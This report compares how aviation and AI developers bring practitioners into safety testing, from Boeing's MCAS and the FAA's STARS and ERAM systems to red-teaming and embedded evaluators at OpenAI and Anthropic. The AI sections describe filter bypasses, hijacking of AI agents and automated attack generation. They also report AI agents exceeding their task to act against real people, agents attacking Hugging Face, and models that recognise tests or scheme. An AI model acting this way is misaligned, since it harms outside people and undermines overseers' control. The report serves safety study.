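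The FAA's estimate assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, but fewer than 400 were in service by March 2019. If the risk were spread evenly over aircraft and years, the chance of another crash in the four and a half months after the first would have been about 1.5%. In the second crash, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 came down six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

False readings are known to have activated MCAS on three flights. Two crashed, and the third had an extra pilot in the cockpit. The 99% assumption was probably much too high, although the crashes could have been bad luck. Other crews may have dealt with the same fault without reporting it, but there would have to be a great many such flights for 99% to be plausible.

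The Ethiopian crash also showed that the standard procedure could fail. According to Aviation Week, the crew used the cutout switches and then tried to move the stabiliser with the hand wheel. The forces on the aircraft made the wheel hard to turn, so they switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. When the aircraft crashed, FAA managers were reviewing a draft report on MCAS. The report found that Boeing had complied with the rules but implied that the assumptions about pilots' reaction time were wrong.

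The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, following similar decisions by China, the European Union and Canada. The 2012 test result became public that October at a hearing of the House committee.

### How far the case supports involving practitioners early

The simulator test is good evidence for involving practitioners early. In two sessions, Boeing learned that a pilot might not stop MCAS in time, something airline pilots had little chance of discovering in 17 months of service. The finding came more than four years before certification, so there was time to add a second sensor. The failure still escaped into service because Boeing did not act on the finding until after people had died.

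Testing more pilots would probably have helped, because Boeing would have found ten slow responses out of twenty harder to dismiss than one out of two. But more testing would not have been enough if managers never saw the results and nobody had to respond to them. Boeing was free to leave the rating unchanged and not inform the FAA. OpenAI's managers also made the final decision in April 2025, when they released an update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts.

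Finding the fault after release did not guarantee a response either. By December 2018 the FAA knew about MCAS and had predicted more crashes. Unlike the test pilot, it had the power to ground the MAX, but it did so only after the second crash.

The case doesn't show what share of dangerous faults Boeing's test pilots caught, because investigators had no reason to look for faults that the pilots had found and engineers had fixed.

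### Reforms since 2020

In November 2020 the FAA allowed US airlines to fly the MAX again after approving changes to its design and pilot training. The next month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, and about failures they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic. MCAS would have fallen under the first requirement. The second still depends partly on the manufacturer's judgement of how severe a failure would be.

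The law also requires extensive changes to delegated certification and a review of the FAA's guidance on cockpit design, according to a Congressional Research Service summary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The FAA has since issued two relevant rules. The first, issued in April 2024 (FAA, 2024), requires certain aircraft manufacturers to set up formal systems for identifying hazards and managing risk within one to three years, so some deadlines may run into 2027. The second, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), has been in force since 26 September 2024 and standardises how manufacturers assess the safety of flight controls and other systems. It applies to newly certified aircraft, according to AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024).

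Other changes concern which pilots take part. FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the FAA now includes airline pilots with different levels of experience, from American and foreign carriers, when it evaluates training for a new aircraft. This should give a better idea of how ordinary crews perform, but the pilots are evaluating the training, and it is unclear whether they could get a design changed. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association, an industry group, listed pilot response time and the use of representative pilots among twelve topics for improvement (GAMA, 2023). Its *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests*, published in December 2025, gives guidance on choosing pilots for tests.

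According to the FAA (2022), an expert committee proposed that manufacturers give airlines the assumptions behind their safety assessments, then use feedback from airlines to check those assumptions once aircraft are in service. If crews regularly took eight seconds to do something the manufacturer expected to take four, the manufacturer could find out before an accident. The FAA responded that it would evaluate its existing rules and industry standards.

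The reform that most directly addresses the 2012 test concerns pilot response time. Under the text published by GovInfo, the FAA may not issue a new or amended certificate for the aircraft covered unless the manufacturer shows that it designed the systems around realistic response times. The manufacturer must base these times on test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of what human-factors experts generally accept. A company in Boeing's position would find it much harder to keep assuming a four-second response after one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds. However, the requirement applies only once the FAA has issued a related set of regulations, and it is unclear whether it had done so by late 2026.

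## Pilots and air traffic controllers in the design of automation

Boeing learned early that a pilot might not stop MCAS in time, and did little about it. The FAA did act when air traffic controllers complained about a new display system in 1997, but it had asked for their views so late that changing the screens and controls looked likely to cost more than $190 million.

### STARS and its 98 problems

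The Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS) shows controllers the aircraft within about 50 miles of an airport. In September 1996 the FAA chose Raytheon to supply it. The programme had a budget of $940 million and covered 172 facilities, starting with Boston in December 1998. To save time, the FAA bought a system that Raytheon had developed for controllers in other countries, and cut the time for development and testing from an estimated 32 months to 25.

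According to *Federal Aviation Administration's Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* (1997), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, the FAA acknowledged in a February 1995 planning document that the schedule left no time for human-factors design and that a commercial product might not suit a particular group of users. The FAA later planned to evaluate the original design but never did.

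Early in the project, a member of the controllers' union had led the group that developed the requirements, and controllers and maintenance technicians had helped select the contractor. But the FAA kept the requirements general so that companies could offer existing products. For example, the contract required a shelf with room for the keyboard, the trackball and two pads of paper. Controllers could fit the pads on the STARS shelf only by pushing the keyboard and trackball into an awkward position.

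Once the FAA had signed the contract, union representatives had only an advisory role. Controllers from a range of facilities did not examine the system until about October 1997, when a team from seven facilities visited Raytheon's laboratory. Formal acceptance tests were due to begin in January. These were some of the complaints:

| Feature | STARS design | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Opaque, like those on an office computer | They could hide an aircraft |
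| Screen brightness | Four keystrokes and the trackball, instead of a knob | Controllers had to look away from the traffic |
| An aircraft's recent path | Widely spaced dots, instead of a tail | Movement was harder to see |
| Maintenance alarms | Colours and flashing on the main system, colours alone on the backup | Technicians could misread a failure under stress |

Technicians also complained that no alarm sounded when the system failed, according to Nextgov's *FAA delays STARS rollout* (1998).

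Kenneth Mead, the department's inspector general, told Congress in *Air Traffic Control Modernization* (1998) that later, fuller evaluations had identified 98 problems at the controllers' workstation and 106 at the maintenance workstations. He warned that users did not always agree on which problems mattered or how to solve them. The total of 98 is not a count of safety failures, because the complaints also covered matters such as the weight of the trackball.

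### The price of a late redesign

By March 1998 the FAA had designed solutions that users accepted for 87 of the 98 problems. For instance, icons, function keys and knobs could replace the windows. The previous autumn, the only available estimate had been $1 million and two months' work to make the windows transparent. Mead (1999) reported in *Air Traffic Control Modernization* that the FAA might need another $293.9 million for STARS, including more than $190 million for interface changes.

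GAO's *National Airspace System* (2002), a review by Congress's auditors, helps explain the expense. In Raytheon's commercial product, the software that drew the display was closely tied to the software that calculated aircraft positions, which made the display hard to change. The FAA had Raytheon separate the two. By February 1999 the estimate of new code had grown from 119,000 lines to 370,000, though not all of the growth came from the interface.

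| Estimate | Facilities | First use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 172 | 1998 | $0.94 billion |
| October 1999 | 188 | 2002 | $1.40 billion |
| March 2002 | 74 | 2002 | $1.33 billion |

The cost per facility rose from about $5.5 million to $18 million, partly because the FAA was spreading the development cost over fewer sites. The FAA also spent $90.5 million on interim systems during the delay. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Modernization* (2012) puts the eventual cost at $2.7 billion and attributes the increase to growing requirements and insufficient involvement of users and other stakeholders. GAO does not say how much each contributed.

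When controllers checked an early version of the redesign in December 1998, they still objected to 7 of the original 98 features and raised 10 new problems. The first evaluation may have missed the new problems, or the changes may have caused them. *FAAs new computer system slow during tests* (McHale, 1999) reports that tests the following spring showed that changes suggested by controllers and technicians had slowed the computers down.

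The Defense Department, which was buying STARS for military controllers, chose to take it with very few of the changes. The original design was evidently good enough for some users, or the military cared more about getting it soon. Mead advised the FAA to wait for the military test results before deciding which further changes it needed.

### What earlier involvement might have saved

The FAA took a different approach to the Display System Replacement, which gave new screens to the centres that control high-altitude traffic. In 1996 it signed two agreements with the controllers' union that required a scientific evaluation of the interface and set up a working group to settle disputes. Controllers identified many problems during development, and by March 1999 the FAA had delivered the system to 17 of 20 centres and expected to finish on schedule. This project was probably easier, because it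 reused a lot of software from an earlier programme. Controllers expected to find more problems once they were using the system.

Controllers could have tried a working version of STARS before the FAA signed the contract, because other countries were already using one. A controller used to American equipment would probably have noticed within minutes that a window could cover an aircraft on the screen. The FAA could then have told bidders to keep the display software separate, or allowed more time. Adapting a foreign product to American airspace would still have cost money, so involving controllers earlier would not have saved the whole $190 million.

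Lack of expert time does not seem to have been the main obstacle. In the 1996 fiscal year, the FAA gave union representatives an estimated 516,000 hours of official time, but only 12% of it went to developing and evaluating new systems. A 1994 review of the FAA's previous modernisation programme, quoted in *Human Factors Lessons Learned*, had already recommended involving human-factors experts earlier.

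### ERAM in live use

The FAA's next large system, En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM), replaced the 40-year-old computers that managed high-altitude traffic at 20 centres. Controllers had no part in its design or initial testing. Lockheed Martin built it, and the FAA accepted it after tests at its Technical Center, which could not reproduce field conditions. From then on, the government had to pay to fix any new faults.

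In October 2009 the FAA invited officials to watch the first full switch to ERAM. Escalating problems forced controllers back to the old system after nine and a half hours, according to AIN (2011). The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in Program and Contract Management Contribute to ERAM Delays* (2012) reports that controllers handling real traffic at the first two sites, Salt Lake City and Seattle, saw ERAM sometimes attach flight data to the wrong aircraft or fail to hand an aircraft over to the next controller. In one case, when two aircraft at different altitudes crossed on the screen, the system displayed a nonexistent third and warned of a conflict. Controllers had to retype flight data, which took their attention off the traffic.

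None of the scenarios at the Technical Center had revealed the handover fault. In March 2010, with the union's support, the FAA stopped testing ERAM on live traffic. Controllers at Salt Lake City began using it continuously that October, but it had critical failures at both sites before the end of the year. An independent FAA team then identified 17 hazards and concluded that ERAM was not ready for national use. The agency declared it ready anyway, then postponed introducing it at the next sites. The FAA and the union later agreed on 117 issues to address before expanding its use.

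ERAM reached its last site in March 2015, more than four years late. The official cost estimate had risen by about $330 million, and the inspector general warned that the increase could exceed $500 million.

GAO believes active controllers could have identified some of the issues during design. They would have been less likely to foresee the tracking and handover faults, which involved live radar data and connections between centres. Realistic tests with controllers before the FAA accepted the system would probably have helped more with these faults than extra design meetings. STARS might also have provided a warning, because it used the same tracking software and had similar trouble matching data to aircraft.

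Live use failed to reveal a critical defect that had been in the software for at least a year. Staff discovered it in late 2011 while testing an emergency repair. Some of what controllers did find never reached the people in charge. Senior programme officials had withheld bad news from their superiors. Similarly, Boeing's managers never heard about the slow pilot in the MCAS test.

### The airlines' part in the Boeing 777

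In the same decade as STARS, Boeing involved its customers in the design of the 777 from the start. In January 1990 it asked eight airlines to help define the new aircraft, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Boeing's Seventh Wonder* (1995). Four of the first customers later set up teams in Seattle with full access to Boeing's designers.

McKinzie (1996), who managed the 777 programme at United Airlines, credits the airlines with more than 300 design suggestions. Boeing had proposed a flight deck like the 767's, but the airlines wanted one modelled on the 747-400's. They also asked for electronic checklists, flat displays, quieter windscreen wipers and better sensors to reduce false warnings.

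Electronic checklists and fewer false warnings could well improve safety, but most of the published examples concern comfort, convenience or maintenance. Neither account describes a dangerous flight-deck fault that an airline pilot found and Boeing removed. *IEEE Spectrum* describes the teams in Seattle as engineers, so pilots may have had a smaller role than the programme's reputation suggests. McKinzie's article first appeared in Boeing's own magazine, which was unlikely to publish accounts of dangerous design errors.

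Boeing also built a $370 million laboratory that connected the 777's systems on the ground. Before assembling the first aircraft, it ran up to 400 simulated flights a month for six months and fixed faults in how the systems worked together. A good safety record for the 777 could therefore be due as much to this testing as to the airlines.

### Mode confusion and the Strasbourg accident

An autopilot has several modes, and the same setting can have different effects in each. Mode confusion occurs when the crew misreads which mode is active. On 20 January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. French investigators could not establish the cause with certainty, but one of the likeliest explanations was mode confusion:

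1. The autopilot could follow a descent angle in degrees or a vertical speed in feet per minute. The pilots selected one of these with a button and set the value with a single knob.
2. The crew probably wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a ground speed of 150 knots, this is a descent of about 880 feet a minute.
3. If the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, the same digits meant 3,300 feet a minute, nearly four times as fast.
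4. The display showed "3.3" for the angle and "33" for the speed, so the crew could easily overlook the difference.

Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed in four digits. A pilot looking at an early drawing could have suggested this. But a test pilot concentrating on the autopilot is more likely to notice the active mode than a crew busy with an approach at night, so the fault could easily go unnoticed in testing.

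Airlines helped design the 777, but its pilots could still be confused about which mode the automation was in. In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines 777 approached San Francisco too slowly and hit a sea wall, and three passengers died. The pilot expected the automatic throttle to maintain the aircraft's speed, but it was in a mode that did not. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew's handling of the approach and listed the automation's complexity and Boeing's inadequate description of it among the contributing factors.

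### The reviews of 1996 and 2013

The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) followed an Airbus crash at Nagoya, Japan, in which the crew and the autopilot had worked against each other. The review team studied research, accident reports and pilots' confidential incident reports, and met with manufacturers, airlines and pilots' associations. For every aircraft type it studied, including the 777, which was then a year old, the team heard concerns about whether pilots knew which mode the automation was in. Pilots often asked "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

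The team used whatever information was readily available, so the review can show that a problem was widespread but not how often it occurred. It also found that designers were not reliably learning from experience in service. It recommended that regulators evaluate flight decks for their potential to cause human error, because the existing design rules dealt mainly with workload.

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which brought together regulators and industry, produced 29 findings and 18 recommendations. According to NBAA (2014), it used information from normal flights as well as from accidents and incidents. The information from normal flights is important because incident reports alone cannot show what crews do when nothing goes wrong. The themes included the complexity of the systems and concern that pilots were losing knowledge and skills.

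Surveys can also reach pilots who have never filed a report. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots of highly automated aircraft and a NASA study that questioned about 100 American pilots at the start of their training, a few months later and after about a year. Pilots can report surprises in a survey, but not confusion they never noticed.

### Confidential reports and flight recorders

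In the United States, pilots and controllers can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. Analysts may phone the person who filed the report for more information, then remove identifying details and add the report to a public database. If analysts see a hazard, they can alert the FAA or the manufacturer. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, which gives people a reason to admit errors that nobody else noticed.

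The number of reports does not show how often a problem occurs per flight. In an invented example, pilots of one aircraft type file 100 reports of mode confusion over a million flights, and pilots of another file 20 over 100,000 flights. The second type has twice as many reports per flight. But if pilots of the first type report one case in five and pilots of the second report one in two, the actual numbers of cases are 500 and 40. The first type then has a slightly higher rate, with one case per 2,000 flights compared with one per 2,500. In practice, nobody knows what share of cases pilots report, and that share can jump after a well-publicised accident.

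In flight-data monitoring, an airline downloads recordings from its aircraft and uses software to search them for events such as an unusually fast descent near the ground, whether or not anyone reported them. Analysts look for patterns and can ask the crew what happened, usually under an agreement that protects the pilots from punishment.

Here the airline knows how many flights it has examined, so it can calculate how often fast descents occur. This is not the rate of mode confusion, because a crew may descend quickly on purpose, and a confused crew may correct the mistake before the descent rate crosses the threshold. The recorder shows which mode was active but not which one the pilots believed was active, so combining the recordings with pilots' reports can reveal much more than either does alone.

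### A correction to TCAS

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots of nearby aircraft. If two equipped aircraft are on course to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. If one crew does the opposite, the aircraft may climb or descend together, so the system should reverse its instructions. In the version airlines used around 2000, this reversal could fail when the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude.

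In January 2001 two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly avoided a collision after one crew followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS. TCAS did not reverse its instructions. On 1 July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after a similar conflict, killing 71 people. One crew was following a controller's instruction to descend, and the other was following a TCAS instruction to descend.

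Specialists working for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had found the weakness and proposed a correction before the collision. They kept looking for similar encounters in radar and aircraft recordings, which strengthened the case for the correction. Standards bodies approved a corrected version in 2008, and the European Union gave airlines until December 2015 to install it on existing aircraft.

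Analysts were better placed than pilots to find this fault. A pilot who hears an instruction to descend cannot tell that the other aircraft is descending too, or that the system should have changed its instruction. Monitoring also showed that pilots sometimes misunderstood the instruction "adjust vertical speed" and manoeuvred the wrong way. The new version replaced it with "level off", which pilots could well have suggested during design.

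### Current requirements

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) introduced a general human-factors requirement for the flight decks of large aircraft in 2007. The FAA adopted a similar rule in 2013, seventeen years after its own review had recommended human-factors evaluations. Both rules require equipment to behave predictably and to help the crew detect and recover from errors that the manufacturer can reasonably expect.

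The 777-9 is the first aircraft for which Boeing has used simulator tests with airline pilots to help show that it meets the newest version of these requirements. Boeing's *Airline pilots advance 777-9 human factors testing* (2026) describes four rounds of tests over three years, with more than 200 pilots and about 70 scenarios. In the final round, crews from five airlines faced malfunctions without knowing what Boeing was testing.

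This is a great improvement on the two pilots in the 2012 MCAS test. If 1 in 100 pilots would mishandle a malfunction, a test of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. But if only 20 pilots encounter that malfunction, the chance is 18%. Boeing does not say how many pilots faced each malfunction. It also does not list any faults that the tests revealed, although observers wrote more than 10,000 notes in the final round alone.

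Rules for AI are less developed. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles and plans but imposes no requirements on manufacturers. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation, which covers machine-learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Under EASA's earlier guidance for such systems, developers should consider how users will understand and override the AI, and collect data once the system is in use to check whether the original safety assessment still holds.

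## Specialist red-teaming at AI companies

When outside experts test a new AI model, the company that built it usually chooses the experts, the risks they look for and the version they test. OpenAI has described how it makes these choices and some of what the experts found.

### How OpenAI runs a campaign

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since 2022, when it was preparing to release the image generator DALL-E 2. Ahmad and colleagues describe a process that goes roughly as follows:

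1. Staff list the risks to test, based on what they expect the model to be able to do, problems with earlier models and likely uses. For each risk, they ask who might cause the harm and who would suffer it.
2. They recruit people who know about those risks. For GPT-4 the priorities included natural sciences and cybersecurity, and for DALL-E 3 they included misleading images and bias. The recruits can suggest further risks.
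3. They decide which version of the model the testers will see.
4. Testers receive instructions and an interface. Some explore freely, while others work through set scenarios. They record each prompt and response, the type of problem, how serious it is and why they think so.
5. Staff check each finding against the company's policies. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or change how the model behaves.
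6. They turn some of the findings into automated tests for later versions.

The list of possible areas includes medicine and law, with suggested questions such as whether a model has become overconfident or invents more citations. Doctors and lawyers would be well placed to answer these, but whether anyone asks them depends mainly on the first step, which OpenAI's staff generally complete before outsiders join.

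The third step involves a trade-off between realism and time.

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards yet | What the model can do in its raw state | Hard to use, and unlike the final product |
| Some safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests | Still unlike the final product |
| All planned safeguards | Whether the safeguards work together | May lack measures such as action against abusive accounts |
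| Released product | What users actually get | Users already have it |

An early version leaves more time for changes, but testers may spend that time reporting faults that the planned safeguards would have removed anyway.

The interface also affects what testers can find. OpenAI sometimes gives them the product itself and sometimes a platform that shows several responses side by side. The platform makes it easier to compare answers, but a doctor using it would be unlikely to notice a missing suicide-helpline banner like the one in ChatGPT Health.

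### Finds that changed a product

Testers of DALL-E 2 found a type of request that got past its filters against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Testers of GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when replying, which could help fraudsters. In response, OpenAI developed safeguards and a test that detects when the model departs from its preset voices. Anyone who talked to GPT-4o for long enough might have noticed the imitation, so this case is better evidence for testing before release than for using specialists.

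OpenAI turned red-teamers' findings on DALL-E 3 into a repeatable test. The red-teamers had found gaps in how the system handled misinformation, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI took some of their prompts, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system either refused each forbidden request or reworded it acceptably before generating an image. Experts' findings can therefore help protect later versions too, but only against the kinds of failure the test covers.

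AI can also look for new failures. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that automated red-teaming produces far more attacks than people can, but has tended to repeat known attacks or invent new ones that don't work. The company has since trained attacking models by rewarding attacks that both succeed and differ from earlier ones.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 people to test a shopping chatbot with and without AI assistants that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With the assistants, the average success rate of the attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But people often accepted the assistants' judgements and drafts with little change, much as doctors did with AI-drafted messages to patients.

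Park and colleagues also interviewed four specialists in responsible AI about what they would need before acting on such reports. The specialists wanted to know what the testers had covered as well as what they had found, and to be able to repeat an attack after a fix. A report that a chatbot once gave a dangerous dose is hard to act on if nobody recorded the conversation that led to it.

### Asking experts what a model can do

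OpenAI distinguishes red-teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards, from what it calls subject-matter expert probing. In probing, experts assess how capable a model is, sometimes with its safeguards removed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such probing for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate websites. A panel of experts tested their own biological scenarios on a model trained to answer any request, even harmful ones. They scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

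The scores help OpenAI decide whether a model is safe to release and how strong its safeguards should be. But a high score may mean only that the model gives correct, useful answers, so it can't count as a caught failure. The method also relies on experts to judge what a novice would find helpful, which can be hard for people who learned the basics long ago. Ahmad and colleagues expect expert judgement in general to get harder as models improve, because testers will need to know more to recognise a dangerous answer.

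OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its methods instead of testing the model themselves. For the launch of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI staff retrained the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. The reviewers recommended changes to this procedure, and OpenAI published a list of the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. A similar list for red-teaming would show how often the company acts on what testers find.

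### Government testers in 2025

In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a team that combined biosecurity experts with experts in attacking AI systems. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again. The two teams met about once a week, and the work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

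AISI had far more access than a real attacker would. It could read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for misuse, and OpenAI disabled its system for banning accounts. OpenAI also switched off individual safeguards so the team could test the others separately. This access let AISI work faster and find some failures that a malicious user would have struggled to find.

AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, or roughly one a week. Some led to changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of the classifiers that detect harmful content. AISI also found settings that let harmful material through without any check, because it tested the whole product as well as the model's answers.

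According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding an attack that worked against all of them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned real attackers before they found one.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent and red-teamed it after its release. CAISI found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. At first it thought the flaws were harmless because of other protections. It then combined them with a way of hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

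Since the attack succeeded so often, a few attempts would have been enough to confirm it. Thinking of the attack was the hard part, and it took knowledge of both ordinary computer security and AI. A team with only one of these skills might have recorded the flaws as harmless. The flaws reached the released product, so this case also supports continued testing after release. AISI's work is harder to assign to either side, because it began before two releases and continued through both.

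Testing can also cause harm. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) says the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing.

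### What the public can learn about outside tests

OpenAI summarises outside tests in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. It gave more detail about its o3 model in a reply published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Apollo Research studies deception by AI models, and its *Scheming research* lists the tests it has contributed to system cards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, examined four companies together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

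| Models tested | Outside testers | What they looked for | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, 2025 | US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs | Key risks chosen for extra checks | Early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and launch candidates |
| OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | Several groups, including METR and Irregular | Autonomy, deception, laboratory planning, hacking | Early checkpoints, some with fewer safeguards |
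| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Apollo Research | Deception, scheming, sabotage | The model itself, compared with pre-release checkpoints |
| Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | METR | Capabilities, and how each company used and monitored AI internally | The most capable internal models |

Most of these testers specialise in evaluating AI, and they looked for deception, hacking and similar dangers. Doctors have influenced OpenAI's models mainly in other ways, such as writing the rubrics for HealthBench. METR's exercise is the most useful for comparing companies, because each company gave METR similar kinds of access and information. But the exercise assessed the companies rather than particular releases, so it doesn't show what any of them changed in a model before launch. METR also gave each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public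 information could appear in the public one.

This information isn't enough to calculate a catch rate. Outsiders would need to know how many hours the testers spent, everything they found, what share the company fixed before release and which failures users discovered later. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biological safeguards across three campaigns, but doesn't say how many faults the testing revealed. For AISI's work, it gives an approximate number of reports, but not the hours spent or how many reports led to a fix. If AISI submitted 15 reports, OpenAI's description would fit whether it fixed 8 of them or all 15.

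Failures found by users would be the hardest part to collect, because someone would have to check whether each one was already present in the version the testers saw or a later change introduced it.

### Late access, secrecy and payment

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, when a dangerous model may already have done harm inside the company. Apollo cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures too, which testers can't examine through the model alone.

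OpenAI can reply that the testers of o3 and GPT-5 saw early checkpoints. This answers the complaint about timing better than the one about scope, because a tester with an early checkpoint may still know nothing about how staff use the model. Early access also doesn't give testers a say in what the product should do.

Confidentiality makes the benefits of red-teaming hard to see. OpenAI requires outside assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements and reviews their publications for accuracy and confidential information. It says it tries to allow publication, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have published assessments after such a review. But contract excerpts that OpenAI released treat the outputs of unreleased models and model versions as confidential. Testers therefore need written permission to describe a fault that OpenAI fixed before launch, while anyone can find and publish a fault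 that remains in the released model. As a result, the public record probably under-reports the testers' successes. One of the excerpts lifts its restrictions after two years, except for trade secrets.

OpenAI also offers to pay all of its outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models. It says payment never depends on the results, and some assessors decline it. Keeping payment independent of results removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an assessor who wants to work with OpenAI again still has a reason not to embarrass it. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that early access itself is valuable, because it can give testers a head start in research or business.

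### Experts on a university chatbot team

Involving experts earlier helps only if they can contribute usefully. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of three developers at an American university who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One of the researchers joined the team for 12 weeks in summer 2025. The experts worked at the university's teaching centre, where they advised lecturers every day.

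The developers first hoped to train the chatbot on recordings of real consultations, but gave up because recording could have damaged lecturers' trust in the service. Four staged conversations produced too little material, so the developers built a simulated lecturer and paid 18 experts to advise it by text. This produced more than 130 dialogues, still too few for training. The team then used AI to generate 1,000 more, which made up most of the training data, and had no time to check them directly before training the chatbot.

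The team also needed criteria for good advice, which a second AI model would use to score the chatbot's answers, much as in HealthBench. The developers wrote a first draft of the criteria and took it to three 90-minute workshops with two experts each, for a total of nine hours of expert time.

The experts noticed that the AI's scores sometimes differed from their own and tried to fix the wording of the criteria. But they couldn't see how a change would affect the scores, so they made only minor edits. Some also had trouble writing criteria because they knew little about how AI works. A tool that rescored a few sample answers after each edit would probably have helped with both problems, since the experts could have learned from the results.

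Later, the developers asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers. The experts had to read each conversation, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. They found this so tedious that the developers took over the ratings, even though the developers had brought in experts because they knew too little about teaching themselves. Some experts also worried about handing over their expertise as training data.

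A large AI company can afford many more experts than this team could, and the study looked at teaching advice rather than dangerous failures. But a larger budget won't necessarily prevent fatigue, and an expert who reads hundreds of similar answers may miss the one that matters. The study's experts were more useful when they tried the chatbot themselves, finding several usability problems that the developers recorded. Clinicians testing a working version of new hospital alerts also found faults that had gone unnoticed during months of discussion on paper.

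### Evaluators working inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements for outside evaluators to work inside the companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* reported that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors.

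The terms of these arrangements differ a good deal. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives METR's terms at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each assessor's own arrangement with OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further details of Apollo's.

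| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected safety tests |
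| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

All three may tell the public how redactions affect their reports. Transluce will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is an important protection because a warning can reach people with authority over the company even if the public never sees it. At Boeing, the chief engineer of the 737 MAX didn't learn about the slow simulator response until after both crashes.

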